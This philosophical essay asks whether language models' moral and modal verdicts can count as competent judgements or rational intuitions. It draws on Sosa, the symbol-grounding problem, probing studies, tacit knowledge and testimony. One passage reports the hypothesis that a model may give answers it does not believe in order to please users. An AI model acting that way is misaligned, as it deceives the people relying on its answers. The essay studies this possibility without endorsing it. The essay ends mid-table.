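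Inarimori argues in his thesis that if a future model understood every case and ignored every irrelevant detail, its verdicts could be worth more than ours. But two such models could still give opposite verdicts on whether free will is compatible with determinism. At least one of them would be wrong, so avoiding the known errors isn't enough to make a model reliable. We would also need some reason to think that the verdicts it gives without those errors tend to be true.

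Inarimori doesn't think even expert philosophers' intuitions could settle the debate about free will, which exists partly because those intuitions conflict. Both sides also claim their theories fit what ordinary people think. Inarimori concludes that ordinary people's intuitions matter most, once we allow for misunderstandings and know what psychological mechanisms produce those intuitions. That makes good sense if the question is about our concept of free will, but it is less clear why the public's intuitions should matter most in deciding whether anyone could really be free in a deterministic universe.

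### Competence or shared training?

A model can give the same verdict in every run without being a good judge. Uniform answers can come from competence, as when people agree on 2 + 2 because they can add. But a model's verdicts might also be uniform because its training text favours one answer, or because post-training rewarded one.

A model's answers can be highly uniform without being reliable. Suppose a model says in 98 out of 100 runs that the necklace thief is responsible, and in 97 out of 100 runs that nobody in a deterministic universe could be responsible for anything. At least 99 of the 200 answers are wrong, whichever view of free will is correct.

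Two models that each answer uniformly can also disagree with each other. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a forum post, includes a model that would push the man off the footbridge because this minimises harm. If that model gave this answer every time and another always refused to push, we couldn't use uniformity to decide which to trust. Even if they agreed, the reason might be that they were trained on the same text.

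We need a case where competence and shared training predict different answers. In Gettier's story, Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because he expects Jones to get it and knows that Jones has ten coins. Smith gets the job himself and happens to have ten coins too, so his belief is true only by luck. If the ending is changed so that Jones gets the job, Smith's belief is no longer true by luck, and most philosophers would presumably say that he knows. A tester could also write a new story with the same kind of luck. For example, Mary sees a parcel labelled "lamp" and believes that there is a lamp inside. The warehouse put that label on the parcel by mistake, but it happens to contain a lamp.

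| | Gettier's story | Jones gets the job | Mary's parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that responds to luck | Doesn't know | Knows | Doesn't know |
| A model that recognises the famous story | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Unpredictable |

If many models gave the answers in the top row, and kept giving them when the tester changed the names, wording and order, their agreement would be hard to explain by memory of Gettier's article. If they all said that Smith doesn't know even when Jones gets the job, they would be repeating the familiar story, and their agreement would not be evidence of competence.

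A model could still pass by picking up philosophers' general habit of denying knowledge in cases of luck, even if that habit were mistaken. Starmans and Friedman found cases where the public's verdicts about knowledge differ from those philosophers usually report, though others dispute this. As a further test, researchers could give models such a case twice, once in its textbook form and once as an everyday story with the same structure. If the models' verdicts matched the philosophers' on the textbook version and the public's on the everyday one, the models would be following whoever usually writes about that kind of story.

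## Do models understand the questions, and are the answers their own?

Someone who speaks no French could memorize a list of sounds to make in reply to a hundred French questions about ethics. His answers might all be correct, but he wouldn't have judged anything, because he wouldn't know what the questions meant. The ability to tell true from false would belong to whoever wrote the list. Sosa's definition excludes him on both grounds, since it requires that the subject understand the proposition and that the ability have its basis in the subject. A language model could fail in either way even if it gave the right verdict about the surgeon every time.

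### Words learned from words

A model that learns only from text seems to face the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad named in 1990. Someone trying to learn Hungarian from a Hungarian dictionary with no pictures would have the same problem. They might learn which words go together, but they would never find out that one of them means "kidney", because every definition would consist of more words they didn't know. As Millière and Buckner explain, the model learns which tokens tend to follow which, but nothing appears to connect the tokens to the things they stand for.

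Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story about a very intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns of their conversation well enough to imitate one of them. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works, because it can't connect the words to anything. If a model likewise can't connect "kidney", "die" and "refuse" to anything, it can't judge the surgeon case by understanding it.

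Part of this argument assumes that a thought is about whatever causes it in the right way. Similarly, a photograph of an identical twin is of the one who stood in front of the camera, though it looks just like both. Cats cause our thoughts about cats, but only text causes a model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer that cats caused much of the text, so a longer causal chain still connects cats to the model. They add that a state can represent something that didn't cause it. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both.

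They have no firm opinion about the octopus. But they point out that scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see, and that a capable enough reader might likewise work out what sort of world produced a text. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences generated by processes with hidden states, and found that the networks' internal activity tracked how probable each hidden state was. This partly supports the idea, though a hidden state in an artificial process is much simpler than a catapult.

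Goldstein and Levinstein also point to models that take in images. But a photograph doesn't show wrongness, so a model that can't see is at less of a disadvantage with "wrong" than with "scarlet". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill make a similar point, which Millière and Buckner discuss. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings, although it is hard to find anything in the world that they name. Piantadosi and Hill think such meanings come from how concepts relate to one another, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations.

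Models can learn a surprising amount from text alone, even about colours. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, some examples matching names for reds to numerical colour codes. It could then match names for blues to their codes.

This view has difficulties too. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections to other words, changing one connection could change the meaning of every word. Millière and Buckner also doubt that statistical connections amount to inferential ones. Someone who says that the surgeon's act is wrong and also that it is permissible has made a mistake, but a word can be improbable without being a mistake.

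Other philosophers start from Kripke's view that a speaker can refer to a person she knows almost nothing about, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to whoever first gave it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in the same way if the model belongs to our linguistic community. Kripke also required the speaker to intend to use the name as others did, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of that intention, and Pepp drops the requirement.

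These replies may establish that "water" in a model's answer refers to water, but Sosa requires more than reference. A child who has just overheard the word "kidney" refers to kidneys when she asks what a kidney is, but she isn't ready to judge the surgeon case. The evidence about colours is more relevant, because it shows a model using relations between concepts to answer new questions. The grounding problem therefore doesn't show that models can't understand moral and modal questions. We learn more about how well they understand them from mistakes such as the contradictory answers about where Fido might be.

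### Does a moral judge have to feel?

"Pain" may be a harder case than "justice". Someone who has been in severe pain seems to know something about why it is bad that she could not have learned from any description. If that knowledge is part of the concept, a system that feels nothing can say that pain is bad without fully understanding what it says. It would be like someone blind from birth who knows that ripe tomatoes are red only because other people have told her.

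According to sentimentalism, moral judgement depends on feelings such as sympathy and disapproval. Lazar asks whether a morally competent system without feelings would be a counterexample. Good verdicts alone would not settle this, since a sentimentalist can reply that the system has merely learned to predict the judgements of creatures who feel. Lazar also asks what would follow if models' moral judgements involved circuits that work like emotions. That would support sentimentalism only if what matters about emotions is what they do rather than how they feel.

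The opposing view is that a moral judge needs only to be sensitive to reasons. Lazar defines competence only in terms of reasons, not feeling. On this view, it is enough for a judge to notice that an operation will hurt, count the pain against operating, and stop counting it once the patient is under anaesthetic. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and it would be strange to say that they can't understand why surgeons should use anaesthetic. But this example isn't decisive, because these people have presumably felt grief or fear and can reason from those, whereas a model, if it feels nothing, has no such experience.

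Even if the argument about pain succeeds, it affects only some questions. If the surgeon killed the young man painlessly, it would still matter that the young man had refused and that he died. Feeling also seems to have nothing to do with whether Smith knows about the ten coins or whether water could have lacked hydrogen. So a system without feelings might be able to judge these cases for itself but still need people's reports to know how bad a toothache is.

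### Whose verdict is it?

A user can tell a model to answer as a strict utilitarian or a cautious family doctor, and may get a different verdict on the surgeon each time. The model's ordinary answers may come from a character too. Lazar describes a theory that a base model is a mixture of billions of possible characters, and that post-training makes one of them, usually called the assistant, dominant. His laboratory tested whether models' choices fit their own rankings. GLM 4.5 Base, a base model, scored 10%, while the best models scored 70–80%. The theory predicts this gap, but base models are also bad at following instructions, which could lower the score by itself.

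Suppose we had a reliable answer key for 100 moral statements, half of them true, and gave them to one model under three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The developer's usual ones | 85 |
| "Answer as a strict utilitarian" | 65 |
| "Answer as a bigot" | 35 |

Whether this shows a competence depends on whose disposition we are measuring.

If the disposition belongs to the model itself, meaning the network with its trained weights, all three rows count. The model then has no general tendency to give true verdicts, because it gives whatever verdicts the instructions call for. A defender could compare the model to a novelist, who can write a bigot's dialogue without becoming a worse judge. However, we can ask the novelist what she really thinks, while the model's answer to that question comes from the assistant, which may be just another character. It would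 help to know whether the model still internally distinguishes true statements from false ones while it plays the bigot.

If the disposition belongs to the character, the assistant has a competence and the bigot doesn't. The assistant's ability is based in the model's weights, since post-training shaped them. It is more doubtful that a character created by a user has an ability of its own. If the user's instructions explain which features of a case matter and how much, a large part of the ability belongs to the user, just as the waiter's remarks about wine came from the expert in his ear.

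Goldstein and Levinstein consider a more extreme version, on which every conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. They suggest this as a reply to the objection that models' answers are too unstable to reveal beliefs. They think this objection is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have minds. On this view, one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem, and each behaves sensibly for as long as it lasts. But an agent that exists for a single conversation may answer only one moral question, so it has no track record. We would have to judge it by other conversations with the same model and instructions, which means assessing the model under those instructions rather than the individual agent.

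That is the most natural place to look for a competence in Sosa's sense, because he requires accuracy only in suitably normal conditions. An instruction to play a bigot would then be like a dark room, where even people with good eyesight see poorly. But it is hard to decide which conditions are normal for a model. Daylight is normal for human eyes whatever anybody decides, but developers choose a model's usual instructions, and companies that build products with the model add their own. The same model could be a competent judge in one product and a poor one in another, so a claim of competence should specify the settings, and testers should check it again when the settings change.

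Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the possibility that models may be stable after all. A model might have one constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and give varying answers because it doesn't always say what it believes. The answers would then be the model's own, but given for the wrong reason. If a model condemns the surgeon because users want to hear that, its verdict doesn't come from any ability the model has to tell true from false.

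They add that an agent built from a language model usually gets its goals from users, and that pretraining, post-training and instructions all influence its behaviour without any clear order of priority. This is a weaker reason to deny that the verdicts are its own. People's moral opinions also come from a mix of parents, friends and books, and we still hold people responsible for them.

### Looking inside

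Researchers can look for beliefs that a model's answers don't reveal. They often train a probe, a small program that predicts some feature of a text from the model's internal activity as it processes the text. But that activity could contain information the model never uses, so Millière and Buckner require both that an internal state carry information about something and that this information guide what the model does. Researchers test the second requirement by altering the internal state and checking whether the output changes to match.

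The best-known success involves the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Their probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the model's activity so that it encoded a different board, its predicted moves changed to suit that board. Later work suggests, however, that the model relies on many separate rules of thumb, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent method.

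Attempts to find a general representation of truth have gone less well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) took probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes did worse than chance. A probe that had only learned which words belong together would fail in this way, because it would accept "Paris is in France" but reject "Paris is not in Spain", though both are true.

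Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like:

- it is accurate;
- it is consistent with the model's other such states;
- researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects;
- the model uses it in producing its answers.

They argue that existing methods don't meet this standard. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models do represent the world, but agree that the evidence about belief is inconclusive.

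The probability of an answer is no substitute for such a state, since a model may just favour the word "no".

Researchers train probes on labelled examples, which raises a further problem for moral concepts. The rules of Othello settle what is on each square, but people have to supply the labels for "wrong". A probe that predicted those labels perfectly might have found the model's representation of what people *call* wrong rather than of what is wrong. To tell which it had found, we would need cases where people are mistaken, along with the correct answers. Lazar wonders what it would mean if models trained in different ways converged on similar representations of moral concepts. Such convergence would be more impressive than agreement in their answers alone, but shared training text could explain it too.

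Internal evidence is more useful for checking which facts a verdict depends on. The story makes clear whether the young man agreed to the operation. Researchers could look for the model's internal state that represents his refusal, change it to represent consent, and see whether the verdict changes. A change would be good evidence that the refusal influenced the verdict, but not that it should have.

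### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, borrows a standard from the philosopher Martin Davies for how much internal structure we should ask for. Some older computer programs have explicit knowledge, stored as rules that they look up. At the other extreme, a system may only *behave* as if it followed a rule. For example, a program that sorts pictures of cats from dogs might be using their ears or their pupils, and we can't tell which from its correct answers. Davies's standard, tacit knowledge, lies between these. We can't simply read the rule off the system, but something inside the system corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

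Davies sets three conditions:

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs mean something.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism produces all of those outputs.
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs with related meanings share some internal property that leads them to that mechanism.

The difference between Anna and Ben illustrates the condition about mechanisms. Anna memorised each answer separately, so making her forget one would leave the others unchanged. Ben uses one method for every sum, so an error in it would make many of his answers wrong.

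Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet the last condition, because they represent the same word slightly differently in different contexts. Budding weakens the condition so that related inputs need only have *similar* representations, which they have in language models. For causal systematicity, she relies on experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited facts inside an early model, GPT-J. In her example, researchers change the stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then gives the new location when the question is reworded, and its description of a walk to the tower includes passing the Brandenburg Gate. Most unrelated answers stay the same, which suggests that a common mechanism produces the answers about the tower.

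Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to rephrased questions, and some changed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge.

That caution matters because, after the edit, the model meets the conditions for tacit "knowledge" that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin as well as it met them for Paris. A systematic bigot would meet them too. Budding's standard therefore bears on whether an ability has its basis in the model, but not on whether the answers are right. To apply it to morality, someone could edit whatever makes a model object to the surgeon, then check whether its verdicts change in other cases about consent but not in cases about, say, promises. If only the surgeon verdict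 changed, the model would look more like Anna than Ben.

### Can models know anything?

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turn five philosophical accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models. In each case the claim must be true, except perhaps in the third:

1. The model believes the claim and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that conflicts with it.
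2. The model believes the claim and has a justification for it.
3. The claim is in the model's store of knowledge, and we can't analyse knowledge any further.
4. The model believes the claim, and only truthfulness motivates the belief.
5. The model believes the claim, and this leads to mostly correct beliefs about relevant matters.

Whether a model counts as knowing something depends on the definition. A small version of Llama 3 gave contradictory answers: platypuses are mammals, platypuses lay eggs, and mammals don't lay eggs. By the first definition, then, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. But it could explain step by step why they are, which satisfies the second definition. The model also satisfies the fifth, since most mammals don't lay eggs.

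The fourth definition, the virtue-based one, follows Linda Zagzebski more closely than Sosa. For Zagzebski, a person with intellectual virtue is aiming at the truth. Sosa describes an intellectual virtue as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error", without mentioning motives. A model that post-training made accurate could therefore have an intellectual virtue in Sosa's sense even if it wasn't aiming at anything.

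Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue-based definition was popular with both groups, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing with it. They differed much more about whether language models know anything:

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Models have knowledge now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
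| Models could have knowledge in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The remaining respondents were undecided or rejected the question. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the philosophers and computer scientists disagree about models because they hold slightly different definitions of knowledge. That may be part of the reason, since computer scientists were more willing to count any true belief as knowledge. But the groups liked the virtue-based definition about equally, so they may also disagree about what models are like. Most of the computer scientists reported understanding language models better than the philosophers did, and most of the philosophers reported understanding epistemology better.

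The sample was a small group of volunteers, and the 11% of philosophers who said that models have knowledge now were only about six people. The survey also illustrated the definitions with a factual claim, that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, so someone who thinks a model can know who wrote a play might still deny that it can know whether the surgeon may operate.

Fierro and colleagues admit that there is no settled test for intellectual virtue in a model. They suggest, among other things, tracing an answer back to its training text and checking that the model can tell reliable text from unreliable. A model that passed this test might well know who wrote *Hamlet*. But if it took its verdict on the surgeon from a trusted book in the same way, that verdict would rest on testimony, like one taken from an ethics lecturer.

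## Does learning from text make every answer depend on testimony?

If a verdict copied from a trusted book rests on testimony, perhaps every verdict a model gives does. Models learn mostly from things people wrote, and an untrained network can't answer anything. The argument has three premises:

1. A rational intuition does not rely on testimony.
2. Everything a model has learned, it learned from human text and human feedback.
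3. Relying on what one has learned from human text and feedback is relying on testimony.

It follows that no model has rational intuitions in Sosa's sense, however often it is right. Models could still be reliable, since a lot of testimony is true. But a model's verdict on the surgeon would add nothing to the verdicts of the people it learned from.

### What understanding needs

The premise about rational intuition is too strong as stated, because Sosa allows such an intuition to depend on any testimony the person needed to understand the proposition.

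Philosophers make a similar allowance for experience in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, a belief has a priori justification if its justification is independent of all experience beyond what a person needs to grasp its concepts. Experience can *enable* someone to understand a claim without being *evidence* for it. Suppose a farmer tells a child that a vixen is a female fox and that vixens are all cunning. Once the child understands the word, they need nothing more to see that "All vixens are female", one of the encyclopedia's examples, is true. To believe another of its examples, "All vixens are cunning", they have to take the farmer's word for it or observe foxes.

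The encyclopedia also considers whether experience counts as enabling when it gives someone an intellectual skill, such as constructing proofs or finding counterexamples. Sosa mentions only understanding, so whether years of reading about ethics count as enabling on his account depends on whether someone who gets better at judging cases also understands them better.

Once the argument includes Sosa's allowance, its third premise must be the stronger claim that models rely on human text and feedback *beyond what understanding requires*.

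### Do models learn only from people?

Many current models learn from more than human text and feedback. Developers also train them on mathematics and programming tasks, which software grades without relying on anyone's opinion of the answer.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes between what a model inherits and what can correct it now. A model trained on chemistry textbooks may benefit from corrections that chemists made long ago, but if the facts change after training, the model can't learn of the change from those textbooks. A model that writes a function, runs it and reads the error message has a current source of correction.

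In ethics the claim is much closer to the truth. People supply both the ratings and the written principles, and no error message appears when a model gets the surgeon case wrong. Reynolds predicts that training on people's preferences should make a model better at conversation before it makes the model's outputs more responsive to the facts. He offers this as a way to test his account, not as a result.

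### Learning from people and taking their word

Learning from people is different from relying on their testimony, because how someone got an ability is separate from what their answer rests on now. Ben learned to multiply from a teacher. When he works out that 17 × 24 = 408, he isn't taking her word for it, and she may never have done that sum. Anna, who memorized the answers, does rely on whoever wrote them down. Both learned from other people, so to tell whether a particular answer relies on testimony, we have to look at how they got it.

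Suppose a model answers that the surgeon may not operate, and it gives this answer because its training text includes hundreds of discussions of Thomson's article that reach the same verdict. The model's verdict then depends on other people's verdicts, as Anna's answers do, and it isn't a rational intuition. That would be true even if the model could have judged the case for itself, because that ability wouldn't explain its answer.

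Suppose the model gets a case that nobody has written about. Five sailors on a drifting ship will die of thirst unless they drink the water a sixth has saved from her own ration. She will die without it, and she refuses to give it up. The captain could take it while she sleeps. The model answers that he may not, but that he may accept the water if she offers it. Nobody gave the model this verdict. If it reached the verdict just from its understanding of refusal and wrongdoing, it relied on human text only in the way Sosa allows.

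But the model may instead have learned a general rule, such as that taking what a person needs to live requires her agreement. Applying the rule to the captain would be an inference from something the model got from other people, and Sosa excludes both inference and testimony. Learning the concept of a vixen is not really different from learning the rule that vixens are female, because anyone who understands the word accepts the rule. Moral concepts seem different. Boghossian argued that a person can make a terrible moral mistake without misunderstanding the word "wrong". If so, understanding a moral question isn't enough to answer it, and the model must have got something else from its training. A human judge would need something else too, and probably got much of it from other people.

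Finally, suppose raters kept preferring answers that condemned the surgeon and never gave a reason. Training would then make the model more likely to answer "no". The raters wouldn't have told the model that the operation is wrong, so their influence would be more like upbringing than testimony.

Sosa discusses a very similar question when he asks whether merely understanding a claim could justify an attraction to it. *A Virtue-Based Account of Intuitions* explains that people can absorb a bias or superstition from their society without perception, inference or testimony. One reply is that they did acquire it in an ordinary way but have forgotten how. Perhaps an uncle told them, and they stayed attracted to the claim after forgetting that he had. But enculturation can also be silent, in which case the person never had a supporting reason that they could forget.

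Training on ratings looks a lot like silent enculturation. Taken literally, the ban on testimony doesn't exclude the resulting verdict, though the verdict may be no better than a prejudice. Sosa disqualifies prejudices because they don't come from a competence, so we can ask whether the model's verdict does. If the ratings left the model able to judge new cases correctly, he could hardly object that people had instilled the ability. He says the dispositions behind simple arithmetic may be "innate or socially instilled", and he still thinks it reasonable to call them competences. Miščević, who quotes this remark, also mentions a world where people memorise arithmetic from a manual full of errors. Their sums may seem as obvious to them as ours do to us, but they don't have knowledge.

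A verdict that raters trained into a model reflects a real ability only if the raters judged well enough to instil one. People will eventually notice the errors in a faulty arithmetic manual, because they can count their change in shops. But raters who share a prejudice may instil it in a model and then reward the model for expressing it, so their ratings may not expose the error.

### Did anybody tell the model anything?

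We could also reject the argument by denying that training on text is testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes testimony as learning from a speaker's say-so. Normally, the hearer understands that someone has asserted something and then believes it. Pretraining doesn't obviously involve either step. It adjusts the model's weights to make the next token more probable, whether the sentence is a philosopher's considered view, a villain's speech in a novel or the wrong option in an exam. The model couldn't believe all these sentences, because many contradict each other.

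This seems right about pretraining as a whole, but it doesn't help a model that merely repeats the usual verdict. Suppose an anthropologist reads ten thousand letters from a village and works out that the villagers condemn lending at interest, though none of them wrote to tell her that it is wrong. If she then calls it wrong just because they do, her verdict still depends on theirs. Sosa can exclude her verdict because she inferred it. But "inference" may describe pretraining as poorly as "testimony" does, which suggests that his list of excluded sources is incomplete. A natural addition would be any reliance on other people's verdicts beyond what understanding requires.

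Documents that a model reads while answering are closer to ordinary testimony. If a user pastes in an article about the surgeon and the model adopts its conclusion, we can at least identify whose testimony the model relied on.

### Could testimony pass on a priori knowledge?

Even if models rely on testimony, they may not need observation to know moral truths. Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that testimony can sometimes pass on a priori knowledge. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) explains the view and why Burge gave it up.

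Suppose a mathematician knows a theorem a priori and tells it to a friend, who understands and believes her. The friend has to hear the words, but Burge held that in suitable cases hearing only triggers understanding and doesn't support the belief. He compared hearing to memory in a long proof, where memory keeps the earlier lines available but isn't a further reason to accept the conclusion. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes his description of such a process as one that "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". If Burge is right, the friend could know the theorem a priori without having followed the proof.

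Burge supported this with a thought experiment about creatures who never hear or see one another's words. A reliable physical process carries each assertion from one mind to another. These creatures could understand and learn from each other without using their senses, so he thought our justification might not come from perception either.

By 2011 Burge had changed his mind and concluded that the justification is empirical, though "barely empirical". His reason was that people can only find out what others assert by perceiving sounds or marks, and they understand each other reliably partly because they perceive these reliably.

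His reason for giving up the view applies less clearly to language models. Text reaches a model as tokens, not as sounds or shapes, which is a little like receiving assertions directly in the mind. One could reply that distinguishing tokens plays the same role for a model as distinguishing sounds does for us.

But even if the original view were true, it wouldn't give models rational intuitions, because Sosa excludes testimony whether or not it passes on a priori knowledge. At most, the view would let models inherit such knowledge from people who have it, and even this is hard to apply to a training text. As Malmgren explains in *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), Burge thinks a hearer is entitled by default to rely on the rationality of her source. A model's verdict on the surgeon may have thousands of sources, including both careful philosophers and bigots, and the training text doesn't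 show which of them know the answer.

### Williamson's criticism of the distinction

Timothy Williamson doubts that the distinction between enabling and justifying experience can be relied on this heavily. In *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?* (2024), he describes a mathematician who writes down a long proof late at night and checks it the next morning. At one point she has to recognise an instance of modus ponens, the step from "If A, C" and "A" to "C". She does so by its pattern on the page, much as a chess grandmaster recognises a position. She probably acquired this skill through sense perception, perhaps by trial and error.

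Her past experience taught her what "if" means and also made her good at spotting the pattern, but it isn't evidence for the theorem. Williamson's earlier paper *How Deep is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?* describes this role as "more than purely enabling but less than strictly evidential".

Williamson thinks that perception can also influence which intuitions a person is disposed to have. He compares this to a computer whose inputs modify its program, so that none of its outputs need be independent of its inputs. His comparison is about people, but it describes a trained model almost literally. If Williamson is right, there may be no good answer to whether human text justified a model's verdict or merely enabled it, and the same would be true of a person's upbringing and her verdict.

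Other philosophers defend the distinction. *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* (2010) criticises his use of the intermediate role, and *Williamsonian Scepticism about the A Priori* argues that an oversight undermines his central analogy. *Experience and reasoning* challenges the distinction, as Williamson does, arguing that the experience that forms a person's ability to reason still matters to how good her reasoning is, even though it isn't evidence. This fits models fairly well, since a model's having learned to judge cases from prejudiced writing is a reason to distrust its verdict on a new case, even if no sentence in the writing served as evidence for that verdict.

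Anna and Ben differ whether or not we keep the traditional distinction. Both relied on past experience, but only Ben could have answered a sum without being told the answer.

### Would people pass?

People also get many of their moral opinions from parents, teachers and friends. If learning from others were enough to disqualify a verdict as a rational intuition, people would have hardly any.

People also have experiences of their own, such as feeling pain or seeing what happens to someone whose friend betrays her. These experiences may well make them better judges than models, but they don't help people meet Sosa's condition, which excludes perception, memory and introspection as well as testimony. Someone who condemns a betrayal because she remembers how it felt to be betrayed isn't relying on understanding alone, unless she needed that memory to understand what betrayal is.

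It is hard to find a reading of the condition that people meet and models can't. Both can meet it when they judge a new case if a learned sensitivity to moral reasons counts as part of understanding, and neither does otherwise. Models might still lack rational intuitions because Sosa also requires a conscious attraction to assent, but that requirement has nothing to do with where they learned their ethics.

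In practice, though, a model differs greatly from a person who hears about the surgeon for the first time. The person has probably never heard the usual verdict on the case, so we can assume that she is judging it herself. That verdict probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so we need more evidence before we credit the model with a judgement of its own.

### Verdicts reached by reasoning

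A verdict that rests on written reasoning isn't an intuition in Sosa's sense, but it could still be knowledge if the model knows the premises and reasons well. On Burge's account, as Graham explains, deductive reasoning is neutral between a priori and empirical justification, and the conclusion takes its status from the premises. Similarly, we could say that if a model reasons from premises it merely repeats, its conclusion depends on the testimony of whoever supplied them.

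*How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that when a model answers immediately, its answer typically comes from human answers in the pretraining text. The model draws on answers that fit the context and resemble the sources that led to truthful answers in fine-tuning. When a model reasons in writing first, the written steps are more likely to determine its answer.

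If this is right about moral questions too, a model's immediate answers, which look most like intuitions, are also the most likely to depend on other people's verdicts. Its reasoned answers are less likely to be copies, but they aren't intuitions, and the reasoning still relies on assumptions. For example, a model might argue at length that the surgeon may not operate because the young man refused, but simply assume that his refusal matters. We would still have to ask where that assumption came from.

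### Mathematical discoveries

Open problems in mathematics can be used to check whether a model can go beyond its training text. If nobody has written down a solution, a model that solves the problem can't have copied one. It may still have borrowed methods, as human mathematicians do. Researchers also have to make sure the problem was open, since an old article may contain a solution that nobody noticed.

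In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer program can check every step. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but people still need to check that the formal statement means what it should and that the result is new. The manuscripts without formal proofs are weaker evidence, and OpenAI says these results could contain errors, so not all 722 should be counted as discoveries.

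A single correct and new proof would show that a system trained on human writing can do more than repeat it. That would remove one reason for thinking that every answer must depend on testimony. It wouldn't show that the system has rational intuitions, because a proof is an inference. But finding a proof takes more than checking one. Williamson says that the idea for a proof often comes from recognising a pattern. A model that finds new proofs presumably recognises useful patterns too.

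Duede and Davey address the separate question of whether *people* can learn mathematics a priori from a computer. They argue that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did when their program helped prove the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The program only automated the kind of reasoning human mathematicians use. Language models are too opaque for us to say the same about them. But Duede and Davey think that attaching a proof-checker solves the problem, provided the checker automates the way people check proofs. We can then trust the proof without knowing how the model found it.

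Williamson explains that a computer can check a formal proof because a mechanical procedure can settle whether each step follows the rules from the form of the symbols alone. Ethics has no equivalent way to check an answer. A similar program could check that "the surgeon may not operate" follows from "nobody may kill a patient who refuses" and the facts of the case, but it couldn't check whether the first premise is true, and someone who cares only about the number of deaths would deny it. Mathematicians also have to start from unproved axioms, but their disagreements about ordinary theorems rarely come from rejecting the axioms.

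Developers can reward a proof for being correct, but not a moral verdict. So a model could make discoveries in mathematics and still get all its moral starting points from people.

### Testing for dependence on the training text

The easiest precaution is to switch off web search so that the model can't look up a verdict while it answers. This doesn't remove the influence of verdicts in its training data. Williamson makes a related point about a person who sees a black swan and deduces that not all swans are white. Although her last step is pure thought, her knowledge still depends on what she saw.

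Testers can also write cases that are not in the training data. Kilov and colleagues did this with unpublished stories, but they changed too much else to show how much unfamiliarity mattered. Even a new story may call for a familiar verdict. For example, a model could treat the new case of the drifting ship as the surgeon's case with water in place of organs.

Researchers can sometimes trace an answer to the stage of training that produced it. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, did this for models' statements about their own consciousness. She used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers publish their training data and saved copies of the models from different points in training. She collected about 90,000 continuations of test prompts from 66 of these copies, which came from pretraining and three stages of post-training.

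The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues that developers use for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made it normal for the model to speak as an AI, and later training on preferences suppressed claims to be conscious. Fine-tuning used roughly 0.6 billion tokens, about 0.015% of the 4 trillion used in pretraining. A tiny part of a model's training can therefore determine what it says on a subject.

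When Šekrst also removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the fine-tuned models largely went back to behaving like base models. Removing the markers had a bigger effect than any of her rewordings of the questions.

She concludes that trained denials of consciousness are no better evidence than trained claims to be conscious, because neither depends on whether the model is conscious. We shouldn't simply extend this conclusion to ethics, because people who judge the surgeon's case can at least think about the case, while the people who train a model can't look inside it to see whether it is conscious. Verdicts on the surgeon's case may be evidence about right and wrong, and a model trained on them may inherit some of their value as evidence.

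The method would transfer easily to the surgeon case. Researchers could count the passages that condemn the surgeon at each stage of training and see when the model begins to condemn him. They could also ask the question with and without the hidden markers. If the model condemned him only with the markers, the verdict would probably come from post-training. But Šekrst's largest model had only 1.4 billion weights, each new family of models needs its own study, and outsiders can't get the training data for most leading models.

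The most direct test would be to delete every passage that gives a verdict on taking something from a person who refuses, train a new model on the remaining text, and test it on clear cases of that kind. Researchers would also need to ask factual questions about the same stories, such as whether the sailor agreed to give up her water. These would check that the model still understood what refusing is, which matters because Sosa allows reliance on whatever is needed for understanding. The table shows three invented results for a test on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%.

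| | Moral verdicts correct | Factual questions correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
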